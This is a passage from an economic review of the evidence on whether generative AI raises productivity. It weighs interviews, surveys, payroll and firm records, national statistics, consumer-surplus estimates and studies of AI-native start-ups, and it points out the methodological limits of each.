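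Anthropic also sells the models. It benefits if customers blame weak returns on their own organisation instead of on Claude, and if they respond by using Claude more widely. Still, the study includes many findings unflattering to the product, such as unread output, abandoned tools and a fifth of rated uses with no value.

Interviews at companies outside Anthropic's customer base partly support its findings. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from a project at the MIT Media Lab, drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. It found that generic chatbots spread easily but mostly helped individuals, while tools designed for a particular task usually failed to reach regular use. It attributed these failures to tools that did not fit daily workflows or learn from corrections. Anthropic's interviews also found that fitting AI to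 the work is the hard part, but the MIT report puts more of the blame on the tools.

In the report, about 60% of organisations had evaluated a task-specific tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into full use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The report's famous claim that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI is much weaker than it sounds, because the 95% includes organisations that never tried a task-specific tool and the report does not count savings that individual workers made with chatbots. The project behind the report also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it stands to benefit if older tools fail.

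### What workers report

Surveys reach far more people than interviews do but collect much less detail from each. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming asked American workers how much longer their previous week's work would have taken without generative AI. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours on average, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. About a fifth reported saving four hours or more, and a third an hour or less.

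Averaged over all workers, including those who had not used AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours. Bick and colleagues used a standard model of production to estimate that this could raise the economy's labour productivity by 1.1%. In a later round of the survey, in August 2025, the saving was 1.6% of all hours. These figures are based on workers' own estimates, which can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Office workers may judge better than programmers using unfamiliar tools, but their estimates are still not measurements.

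The 1.4% average is small partly because only about a quarter of the workers used AI that week. If everyone had used it and saved as much as the users did, the average would have been 5.4%. That figure is too high, because the first people to adopt a tool tend to be those whose work suits it.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the past three years.

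The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts are consistent with each other, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people is about 1.5% more per person. The productivity forecast amounts to slightly under half a percentage point a year, which is between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, though those concern total factor productivity. Executives have little past evidence on which to base such forecasts, and those whose firms have seen no effect in three years may be repeating what they have read about AI.

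In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37% of companies saw an effect on profit from AI. In the 2025 edition, 39% attributed some operating profit to AI, and most of those put it below 5% of the total. The two surveys questioned different sets of companies, so the small difference probably means nothing, but neither result suggests a boom.

The most favourable answers are in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* from Anthropic, which sells AI. In it, 80% of organisations said their investments in AI agents were already bringing measurable returns. The main challenges they named were integration with other systems (46%), data quality (42%) and managing change (39%).

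| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Hours that AI saved workers last week | 5.4% among users, 1.4% among all workers |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Effect on the firm's productivity or employment in three years | None at more than 80% of firms |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Effect on the company's profit | Some effect at 37% |
| Anthropic | Measurable returns from AI agents | Already arrived at 80% of organisations |

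The last two rows are compatible because a project can pay off without visibly changing a company's profit. Suppose a company with yearly costs of $50 million spends $20,000 on an agent that saves $50,000. The return is 150%, but the company's costs fall by only 0.06%, so its finance director could truthfully answer yes to Anthropic's question and no to McKinsey's.

### Why workers and their employers answer differently

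Small time savings spread over many people are also hard for an employer to see. At a firm of 500 people with average AI use, about 130 would save roughly two hours a week each. The total is 280 hours a week, equal to seven full-time staff, but no manager gets seven spare people to reassign. A change in prices or the loss of one customer would hide the effect in the accounts.

Some workers also keep the time AI saves them. One executive in Anthropic's interviews discovered that employees were hiding the 10 hours a week they saved so they could walk their dogs. A private equity manager suspected that some staff at companies the fund had invested in were working half days. Only 1% of the rated uses gave employees more rest, but the real figure is probably higher because the interviews were with managers, who wouldn't know about rest that employees hid.

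Employers may not know that their workers are using AI tools. Challapally and colleagues found that workers at about 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A worker in that situation could report a saving that executives cannot attribute to AI.

Workers may overestimate how much time they save, and the sender of a long AI-written memo will not subtract the time that colleagues spend on it. Danish payroll records show almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, which could mean either that workers overestimate their savings or that they keep the saved time for themselves. Records of how people spend their working hours would help to distinguish the two. If workers keep the time they save, their hours of real effort should fall while their output stays the same, whereas if they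 are mistaken, neither should change.

Most companies also haven't decided what to do with the saved time. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives as saying that businesses have spent billions of dollars giving staff AI tools, but that most have yet to work out the next step.

### Whether redesign causes the value

McKinsey's surveys support the same conclusion as Anthropic's interviews. In a survey published in March 2025, McKinsey found that, of 25 company characteristics, redesigning workflows was most strongly linked to generative AI having an effect on profit. Only 21% of the companies that used generative AI had fundamentally redesigned any workflows.

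McKinsey, like other consultancies, earns money by helping companies reorganise. This affects which questions it asks in the survey and which result it puts first in the summary, though it doesn't make the result false. Executives who answer the survey will also be inclined to credit later profits to a redesign they have paid for.

A more serious difficulty is that causation may run the other way. Companies may reorganise mainly where AI already works well, because there is little reason to rebuild a process around a tool that fails. Reorganised uses would then tend to be the more valuable ones even if reorganising added nothing.

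Reorganising can appear to make AI more valuable even when it has no effect, as an invented example shows. A company has 100 processes. AI works well in 30 of them, where it is worth 10 a year each, and poorly in the other 70, where it is worth 2 each. The company reorganises 24 of the processes where AI works well and seven of the others. AI is worth an average of about 8.2 a year in the reorganised processes and 2.7 in the rest, only because the company mostly reorganised processes where AI works well.

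| Processes | AI works well | AI works poorly | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganised | 24 | 7 | 8.2 |
| Left as they were | 6 | 63 | 2.7 |

Reorganised processes look three times as valuable, although the reorganisation added no value. A survey that recorded only the final value and how much the process had changed would find a strong link between the two.

The interviews include examples that fit each direction. At the construction company, AI first took over the morning calls and the manager's job changed as a result, so much of the value may have come before the reorganisation. The law firm, however, went back to its old conflict checks even though the AI tool worked. Its case shows that a working tool isn't enough to produce a redesign, but not that a redesign would have been worthwhile.

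The randomised trial with 515 start-ups provides better evidence that reorganisation has an effect of its own. Both groups had the same tools, so differences in how well AI worked cannot explain the revenue gap. However, redesign may not be the only cause of the extra revenue.

Interviewers could better test whether reorganising work makes AI more valuable by visiting the same companies twice. At the first visit, they would record how much each AI use was worth before any reorganisation, using output records where those exist. A year later, they would compare the uses that companies had since reorganised with others that had started out equally valuable. If the reorganised uses had not become more valuable than the others, the link between reorganisation and value in Anthropic's interviews and McKinsey's surveys would mostly reflect companies' choice of where to reorganise.

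## Company accounts, payroll records and national statistics

Companies file accounts and payroll records whatever their managers think of AI, so these records avoid the problem of people misjudging or hiding the time they save. But the workers and firms that adopt AI early are often the ones that were already doing well, so a simple comparison with non-adopters overstates the gains from AI.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

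In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey about chatbots to Danish payroll records. They invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 of them, at 7,000 workplaces, answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark supplied monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

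Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users where the employer encouraged chatbots, and about 4% more where it did not. But the same gaps existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how much pay had changed since November 2022 for users and non-users in the same occupation.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 version of the study, had put the limit at 1%, so the update is less precise but reaches the same conclusion. The result holds for people who use chatbots daily, those who say they save more than an hour a day, and those whose employers provide a chatbot and training.

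The estimate would be biased if users' and non-users' pay would have changed differently without chatbots. Users' pay had been growing slightly faster before 2022, and the main estimate subtracts that trend. A worker's decision to use a chatbot may reflect how well her career is going, but her employer's policy is less likely to, so Humlum and Vestergaard also repeated the analysis using only differences in employers' policies. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbots and 6% banned them. Firms' measured characteristics, such as age and size, explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. The estimated effect on pay was still close to zero.

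The evidence is therefore strong on pay and hours but weaker on productivity. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not see what firms produced after chatbots arrived. Danish users reported saving about 3% of their hours. If all of that time became extra output and employers passed a third of the gain on to staff, pay would rise by 1%, too little for the updated study to detect.

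Humlum and Vestergaard also found that total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed no differently from hours elsewhere, again to within 2%. In the United States, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Young people's share of jobs fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points up to December 2024, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest effect consistent with the Danish data would explain only about 0.14 points of that fall. The Danish records end before most companies had AI agents, so they are not enough to determine what caused the American fall after 2024.

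In the Danish records, however, chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or office work, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' pay. Chatbots may have helped them get jobs they lacked the training for, or people who had just changed jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. Too few people moved to change users' average pay.

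### Saved time that does not become output

*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, describes an "aggregation paradox". Workers in Denmark, South Korea and the United States report saving a few per cent of their hours, yet output, pay and recorded hours have not changed. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: workers rest in the time they save, they spend it on tasks that AI does not help with, or they produce better work that nobody measures.

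The best evidence on rest comes from the Korean survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Users rated their output on each task relative to a pre-AI level of 100. Those who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). More than a third of users said their output had fallen, and two fifths of that group attributed the fall to unfamiliarity with the tools.

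That correlation is less precise than it looks. If all saved time became output, a worker who saved 10% of her hours would produce about 11% more. The survey's estimate of the increase is zero, but its margin of error is about 3 points, so almost a third of the saved time could have become output. The figures for time saved and output are both workers' own guesses, and errors in them would make any real link look weaker.

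The Korean researchers conclude that workers take the gain mainly as leisure during working hours. They report that leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. But if people are active for at least four fifths of their time at work, cutting that active time by 3.8% frees at least 3% of their total time at work. Leisure then accounts for less than half of the saving, so "mainly" is too strong.

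Among Danish chatbot users, by contrast, about 85% said they moved saved time to other tasks, around 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks. Respondents could choose several answers. People may be reluctant to tell a government survey that they rest more, so the true figure for leisure is probably higher than the Danish one.

The value of moving time to another task depends on the task. In Korea, a single task accounted for about 70% of a typical user's saving, so AI barely sped up most of the rest of the job. Some of that remaining work may benefit from extra care, as in Gans's focus mechanism, and some may not. AI also creates new work. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, about 42% involved producing content, 35% involved checking AI's output or complying with rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace.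 A tenth of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

These uses of time affect future output differently. Time spent fitting AI into a workplace is an investment that should raise output once the work is done. A teacher who checks homework for AI will have to keep checking it. If workers are resting, output could rise quickly once employers notice. The economist Alexander Bick, quoted in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, thinks firms will realise sooner or later and "are just going to expect more output".

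Unmeasured quality is the hardest explanation to test. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reports an argument by the economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality. If AI helps one shop write clearer and kinder replies, customers may buy more from it, and the gain will appear in its accounts. If every shop improves at once, the gain may not appear in any accounts. The Alibaba trial shows that some quality gains are real, since customers' ratings rose, although repeat contacts did not fall. Nobody has shown that such gains are large enough to explain the paradox.

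### Firms that employed more AI specialists

Company accounts offer a more direct measure of output than pay does. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures each firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff with AI skills. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports that from 2018 to 2024, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more at firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average firm and one that invests clearly more than most. Total factor productivity at the faster-investing firms grew 7.5 points more, or a little over one point a year.

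Well-run firms may both hire AI specialists and grow quickly. The researchers found that earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring, and industry or pandemic shocks could not explain the link. The absence of a link in the earlier decade also counts against this explanation, because if good firms simply tended to hire such people, they should have grown faster then too. However, firms chose how much to invest, and a firm may hire AI staff because it expects to grow. Controlling for its past growth would not remove that problem.

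Babina and colleagues trace the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge that a firm builds into its own systems, data and routines. They judged from job descriptions that 58% of AI jobs create such knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs, and found that the gains came from those AI jobs. Babina adds in *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains took several years to build up and were especially strong at firms that started with little organisation capital. She concludes that AI creates most value when firms build reusable capabilities, and less when they only automate single tasks.

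This counts against the simplest kind of add-on use. But a company that buys chatbot licences for all its staff and hires no AI specialists would count as investing nothing, so the study barely covers the most common way of adding generative AI. It is also better evidence for fitting AI to a company's own knowledge than for redesigning its processes, which is a different change. The support tool in *Generative AI at Work*, for example, was specific to the firm because it learned from the company's own best agents, but the agents' process stayed the same.

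### Early losses in factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures a J-curve in the most detail. It uses surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, which covered industrial AI that predates generative tools, such as cameras that spot faulty goods or software that schedules production. Only about 23% of plants used any industrial AI in 2021.

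Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after allowing for many other differences between plants. This comparison understates the loss if better plants adopt AI first. To address this, the researchers used an instrument, which is something that affects whether a plant adopts AI but doesn't otherwise affect its productivity. Their instrument was whether a lack of AI skills had held the plant back, and using it raised the estimated loss to about 44%.

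McElheran and colleagues do not regard 44% as typical. It applies to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the skills, not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted it anyway. Plants that lack AI skills probably differ in other ways too, so the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

Accounting rules alone do not explain this dip, because the plants' operations were also disrupted. They held more half-finished goods between steps, invested more in robots and cut jobs. Changing one step in a factory can disrupt the steps on either side, as in the tightly linked company in Agrawal and colleagues' model. An add-on office tool, such as an email assistant, should cause much less disruption, so generative AI may bring a shallower dip when companies use it this way.

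Gains came later, mostly to younger plants. Among these, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% higher employment growth, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Older plants suffered most of the early losses, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had previously made them productive.

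The later gains are less certain than the early losses. The average covers only firms that survived, so it overstates the gain if AI drove others out of business. The researchers also did not know the year each plant adopted AI, and their data end in 2022, so they could not say how long a plant takes to recover its losses.

### What listed companies told investors

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), Rice and Guerrini, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, compared firms before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used a language model to search more than 340,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, for evidence that a company was using AI. The model's classifications matched human judgements on 87% of a sample of sentences. The economists counted a firm as an adopter once it had described using AI in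 two quarters in a row.

Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms before they adopted AI. Rice and Guerrini therefore paired each of 1,296 adopters with a firm in the same sector that never adopted AI and had similar size, profit margins, debt and past growth. The table shows the difference in yearly growth between adopters and their matched firms.

| Yearly growth in | Before ChatGPT's release | From ChatGPT's release onwards |
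|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points, which could be chance | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points, which could be chance |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points, weakly significant |

Before ChatGPT, companies that adopted AI fell behind on revenue but did not cut staff, which looks like the initial dip of a J-curve. Afterwards, they hired more slowly and their revenue per employee began to rise. Rice and Guerrini suggest that generative AI replaces more labour than earlier AI did, and that the curve's upswing has begun.

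Other explanations fit the same numbers. A firm that adopted AI in 2020 contributes its first years to the left-hand column and its later years to the right-hand column, so the improvement may come from older AI projects starting to produce results rather than from generative AI. Pairing firms removes only the differences that the researchers could measure. Managers who are already planning to hire less may talk about AI to reassure investors, and the study would then attribute the slower hiring to AI.

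In 2015, about 80% of the firms that discussed using AI on these calls were talking about products for customers. By the end of 2025, about 46% described both products and internal uses, and about 20% described internal uses alone. Rice and Guerrini did not report separate results for the two kinds of use, and managers rarely explain on the calls whether an internal tool changed the process around it.

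Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, combined workforce records for 21,559 American firms with their spending on AI through Ramp, a business payments company. Employment grew by roughly 10% after adoption at the firms that spent the most on AI, while light spenders had no significant change. Growing firms spend more on most things, so growth may have caused some of the AI spending. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp.

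One reason these studies have conflicting results, according to Babina's 2026 review, is that their data measure different things. Employing AI specialists, buying AI software and telling investors about AI can all count as adoption, and a firm may do one without the others. None of these studies compares firms that added AI to an unchanged process with firms that redesigned the process.

### US productivity since ChatGPT

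If productivity gains from AI were large enough, they would appear in national statistics even where firms did not attribute them to AI. In its latest official figures, from November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in non-farm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The other figures below come from Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, and the St. Louis Fed.

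| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | About 3% |
| The 2010s | About 1.5% |
| 2023 | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has been faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the earlier computer boom. Over 2023 and 2024, productivity rose about 0.9 points more than it would have at the 2010s rate. This is close to the 1.1% that Bick and colleagues estimated generative AI could have added by late 2024, based on workers' reports of the time they saved.

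The match is probably a coincidence. Bick and colleagues' figure depends on workers turning saved time into output, and the Korean survey suggests that much of that time doesn't become output. Productivity also rose and fell sharply during the pandemic, which makes the years just afterwards hard to compare with a normal trend. Syverson thinks these swings were mostly a measurement effect, caused by changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. Productivity growth changed by 0.7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, about as much as the yearly effect that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI.

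In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, company finance chiefs reported that AI investment raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. If that were true of the whole economy, AI would account for most of an ordinary year's productivity growth. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived.

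If AI is raising productivity, it should rise most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson compared sectors and found this pattern, but it is weak and depends on how he treats retail. The differences he was looking for are small. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, AI saved 2.6% of work hours in information services and 0.6% in leisure, accommodation and other services. Even if workers turned every saved hour into output, information services would have gained only about two percentage points on the other group since 2022, which a good or bad year for either sector could easily hide.

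Syverson concludes in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group that nobody yet knows for sure whether AI has raised productivity across the economy, which is a fair reading of the figures. AI use has spread widely since 2024, but productivity growth has not risen further. This is weak evidence against a large effect so far, though it does not rule out a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

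### Why national totals cannot separate add-on use from redesign

No one could tell which way of using AI had caused even a clear jump in national productivity. In this invented example, every worker produces the same amount before AI, and three economies each gain 1%.

| Economy | Add-on use | Process redesign | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half of workers produce 2% more | None | 1% |
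| B | None | One worker in 20 produces 20% more | 1% |
| C | Half of workers produce 4% more | One worker in 10 produces 10% less while the firm reorganises | 1% |

A government that saw only the last column could not tell the economies apart, although their prospects differ. Economy A may have little more to gain from the same tools. Economy B could gain much more if other firms copied the redesign. Economy C is in the dip of a J-curve, but gains from add-on use hide the dip. Sector figures do not distinguish such cases either.

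To separate the effects of add-on AI and redesign, researchers would need records that link what a company changed to what it then produced. Denmark nearly has such records. Humlum and Vestergaard already know which workplaces gave staff new tasks and training and which only allowed chatbots, and they could add company accounts for 2023 onwards as these become available. If firms that changed people's tasks grew faster than similar firms whose staff used the same chatbots in unchanged jobs, that would be nationwide evidence for redesign. If the two groups grew equally fast, add-on use would look like the cheaper way to get the same gain.

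## New AI products and companies built around AI

Almost all the evidence so far concerns AI added to work that companies already did. The case for new applications rests on products that have made a lot of money or attracted many users, and on companies built around AI from the start.

### The first profitable uses of machine learning

The first large profits from machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, came from predicting what people would click on or buy. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), Bresnahan described two large-scale uses, in engines that match consumers with products and in user interfaces. He put the revenue involved at hundreds of billions of dollars.

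Much of the profit from these uses came from improving systems that large technology companies already ran. At a 2024 conference, recorded in Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bresnahan gave as an example of an impressive use the addition of AI to target matching at Facebook and Google, which decides what to show to whom. Both companies were large, successful and almost entirely digital before they used AI. In his 2024 paper, Bresnahan adds that the early uses occurred where success did not depend on digital transformation, which means rebuilding a company's operations around software and data. These were therefore mostly add-on uses. AI replaced nobody at the matching step, because employees had never picked adverts for each visitor by hand, and the companies were using more computing power for a job that software already did.

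Such a narrow use could be so profitable because a large platform applies it to billions of adverts. Suppose a platform shows 100 billion adverts a year, people click on 1 in 100, and advertisers pay $1 a click, so revenue is $1 billion. If better predictions raise clicks to 1.1 in 100, revenue rises by $100 million with no extra staff beyond the programmers. A website that shows 10 million adverts would gain $10,000 from the same improvement, which is less than the cost of one programmer.

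Some of these clicks, like some of the online retailer's extra sales, may only take sales from rival shops. Bresnahan told the conference that he would not have started with predicting clicks if the aim were economic growth, although it was the most valuable problem for companies to solve.

He counted only a couple of dozen companies with such impressive uses in 2024. About 6% of American companies had some AI application that their managers knew about. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board, told the panel that AI was spreading slowly because a rival can copy the technology almost for free but has to collect its own data. Bresnahan hoped that software suppliers would build AI into the programs that ordinary companies buy, much as graphical interfaces had opened up the personal computer to people without technical training. AI would then spread through add-on use, although he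 also argues in his paper that every path to wide adoption includes digital transformation.

Firm-level data from the same period are more favorable to new products. Alex Xi He, who later co-wrote the study of firms that employed AI specialists, reported in the slides *Productivity Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2022) that AI investment had no effect on firms' productivity but made them grow through product innovation. However, product innovation includes better versions of old products, and his later work found productivity gains in more recent years.

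### What free chatbots are worth to their users

ChatGPT is a new application that had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, less than four years after its launch, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common use for work, and programming made up a small share of conversations.

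Figures on what people use chatbots for at work are less reliable. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a worker survey with classifications of chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. No two of the four measures had a correlation above 0.4. Software that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's job, and a request to shorten a paragraph looks the same from a lawyer as from a teacher.

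Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so national accounts, which value things at their price, miss most of the benefit. Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored measuring it for free digital goods by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give them up.

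Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this method to chatbots. In March 2026 they asked each of 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. A user who refuses $50 values a month of access at more than $50, so the share who refuse each amount is the share who value access above it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through those shares. The median value is the amount that half of users would refuse, and the average is the area under the curve up to $500. They multiplied the average by the number of users and by 12 months to estimate the total annual value.

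| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of a month's access | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Average value of a month's access | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| American adults using generative AI | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Value to all users in a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab later estimated the yearly total at $183 billion for July 2026. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest increase came from new users.

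The average is more than ten times the median because a minority of users say they would need a very large payment. This makes the total sensitive to the $500 limit. The reported average and median are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve and work out the total with other limits:

| Highest value counted per month | Average per user | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | About $39 | About $53 billion |
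| $500, as in the study | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | About $200 | About $280 billion |

The last row extends the curve beyond any amount the researchers offered, so it is only a guess. The curve may already be too high at the top, because it implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, whereas 12% did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider their total conservative because some people value access at more than $500.

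The survey's offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when an offer is real. In an earlier experiment with real money at stake, the median Facebook user required $37.76 a month to leave, according to slides by Brynjolfsson (2025). The same slides give a median of $150 a year for Wikipedia. The typical chatbot user therefore seems to value chatbots about as much as Wikipedia and much less than Facebook, while heavy users value them far more.

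Even the lowest of the three totals is large compared with what chatbot users pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. A newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compared $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue that year. This is the best evidence that a new application has already created a lot of value, if value means benefit to people.

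The $172 billion estimate is weaker evidence about productivity. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday benefits from it but produces nothing that a company sells. In the March survey, 49% of users also used AI for work, and the median work user valued access at about $9 a month more than other users did, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Some of the $172 billion is therefore the benefit employees get from adding a chatbot to their existing jobs. The total can't all be counted as a gain from new applications.

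### Companies built around AI

New companies have no old processes to protect, so they should show most clearly what AI makes possible. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) uses workforce records to compare AI-native firms with other start-ups of the same industry and age. The sample consists of start-ups from Y Combinator, a programme that funds young companies, and American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

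| Feature | AI-native firms compared with similar start-ups |
|---|---|
| Number of staff | 25% smaller |
| Share of engineers | 13% higher |
| Share of entry-level workers | About 15% lower |
| Share of managers | About 15% lower |
| Valuation | Similar |

In the Y Combinator sample, AI start-ups had about 13 workers on average and the others had 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. The AI start-ups were therefore almost 70% smaller. The much smaller gap of 25% suggests that industry and age explain a large part of the raw difference, since young companies are small with or without AI.

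A firm with a quarter fewer staff and the same valuation is valued a third higher per employee. HCAMag reports a larger gap, 76%, among the venture-funded firms. Kim and Koning take such gaps to mean that AI-native firms create more value per employee.

However, a valuation is a price for expected future profits, so a company can have one before it sells anything. If an investor pays $5 million for a tenth of a start-up, the start-up is valued at $50 million. Investors' enthusiasm for AI in these years would raise the valuations of AI firms even if their staff produced no more than anyone else's.

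Output per worker can also move in the opposite direction from sales per worker. A firm's own output, its value added, is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. AI-native firms may replace some staff with computing services, which they buy. In this invented example, the AI-native firm looks a third more productive by its sales and is 11% less productive by its value added:

| | Ordinary start-up | AI-native start-up |
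|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 | 15 |
| Sales | $4 million | $4 million |
| Purchases from other firms, including AI models | $1 million | $2 million |
| Sales per worker | $200,000 | $267,000 |
| Value added per worker | $150,000 | $133,000 |

Revenue and purchasing records for the same start-ups would settle which way the difference runs.

Kim and Koning separate two ways AI can help start-ups stay small. In the process channel, staff work differently because of AI, and in the product channel, the firm builds AI into what it sells. A start-up that reviews contracts, for instance, could give its lawyers an AI assistant or sell software that does the review. Using product descriptions and job adverts, they find that building AI into the product is a primary way start-ups expand knowledge work without large teams. This supports new applications over add-on use, at least among start-ups. The evidence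 is rough, though, because firms describe their products in detail to customers and investors but have less reason to describe their internal routines.

Smaller firms may not reduce total employment. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a separate study in which start-ups needed fewer workers each, but more of them appeared and total employment did not change. Venture capital firms focused on the industries most affected by generative AI made about 8% more investments, and their initial funding rounds were about 12% smaller. But the new jobs may go to different people. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that in Kim and Koning's sample, the share of senior workers was 20% higher at AI-native firms, and their staff were especially likely to have graduated from elite institutions.

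### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic is much larger than these start-ups, with more than 3,500 employees, and it has reorganised much of its work around AI agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the study of its workforce by Wilmers and colleagues. In March 2026, the agents' total working hours overtook those of the human staff, and by August they were six times as high. Software engineers' commits rose fivefold in six months.

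Agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. By the bottleneck formula, a session would be only 1.25 times faster if the agent did its part instantly, but 1.67 times faster if the person answered twice as quickly.

Employees run several agents at once, and an idle agent costs little, so output is limited by how many decisions one person can make. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep five agents busy and gets 12 pieces of work an hour. If the agents become twice as fast, three are enough to fill the person's time, but output is still 12 an hour. Output rises only if each piece of work needs less attention or if some pieces need none.

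The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions used to manage agents rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth and its hiring in non-technical roles explain some of the increase, but even technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more time in meetings. Quiroz-Gutierrez interprets this as a sign that people are spending more time on coordination and decisions while agents do the repetitive work.

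DeLong offers a simple rule for when this kind of trade saves time. If technology lets everyone write three times as fast, everyone also has three times as much to read, so only people who spent more than three quarters of their time writing benefit. Someone who writes for four hours and reads for four would then need 1 hour 20 minutes for the writing and 12 hours for the reading. DeLong's rule assumes that people read everything, but Anthropic's staff leave some of their agents' work unread, and the harm from that depends on the mistakes they miss.

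Jobs changed along with the process. A product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website started using AI for that work and began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Junior employees fell from 21% of technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. AI-native start-ups showed a similar but less steep decline.

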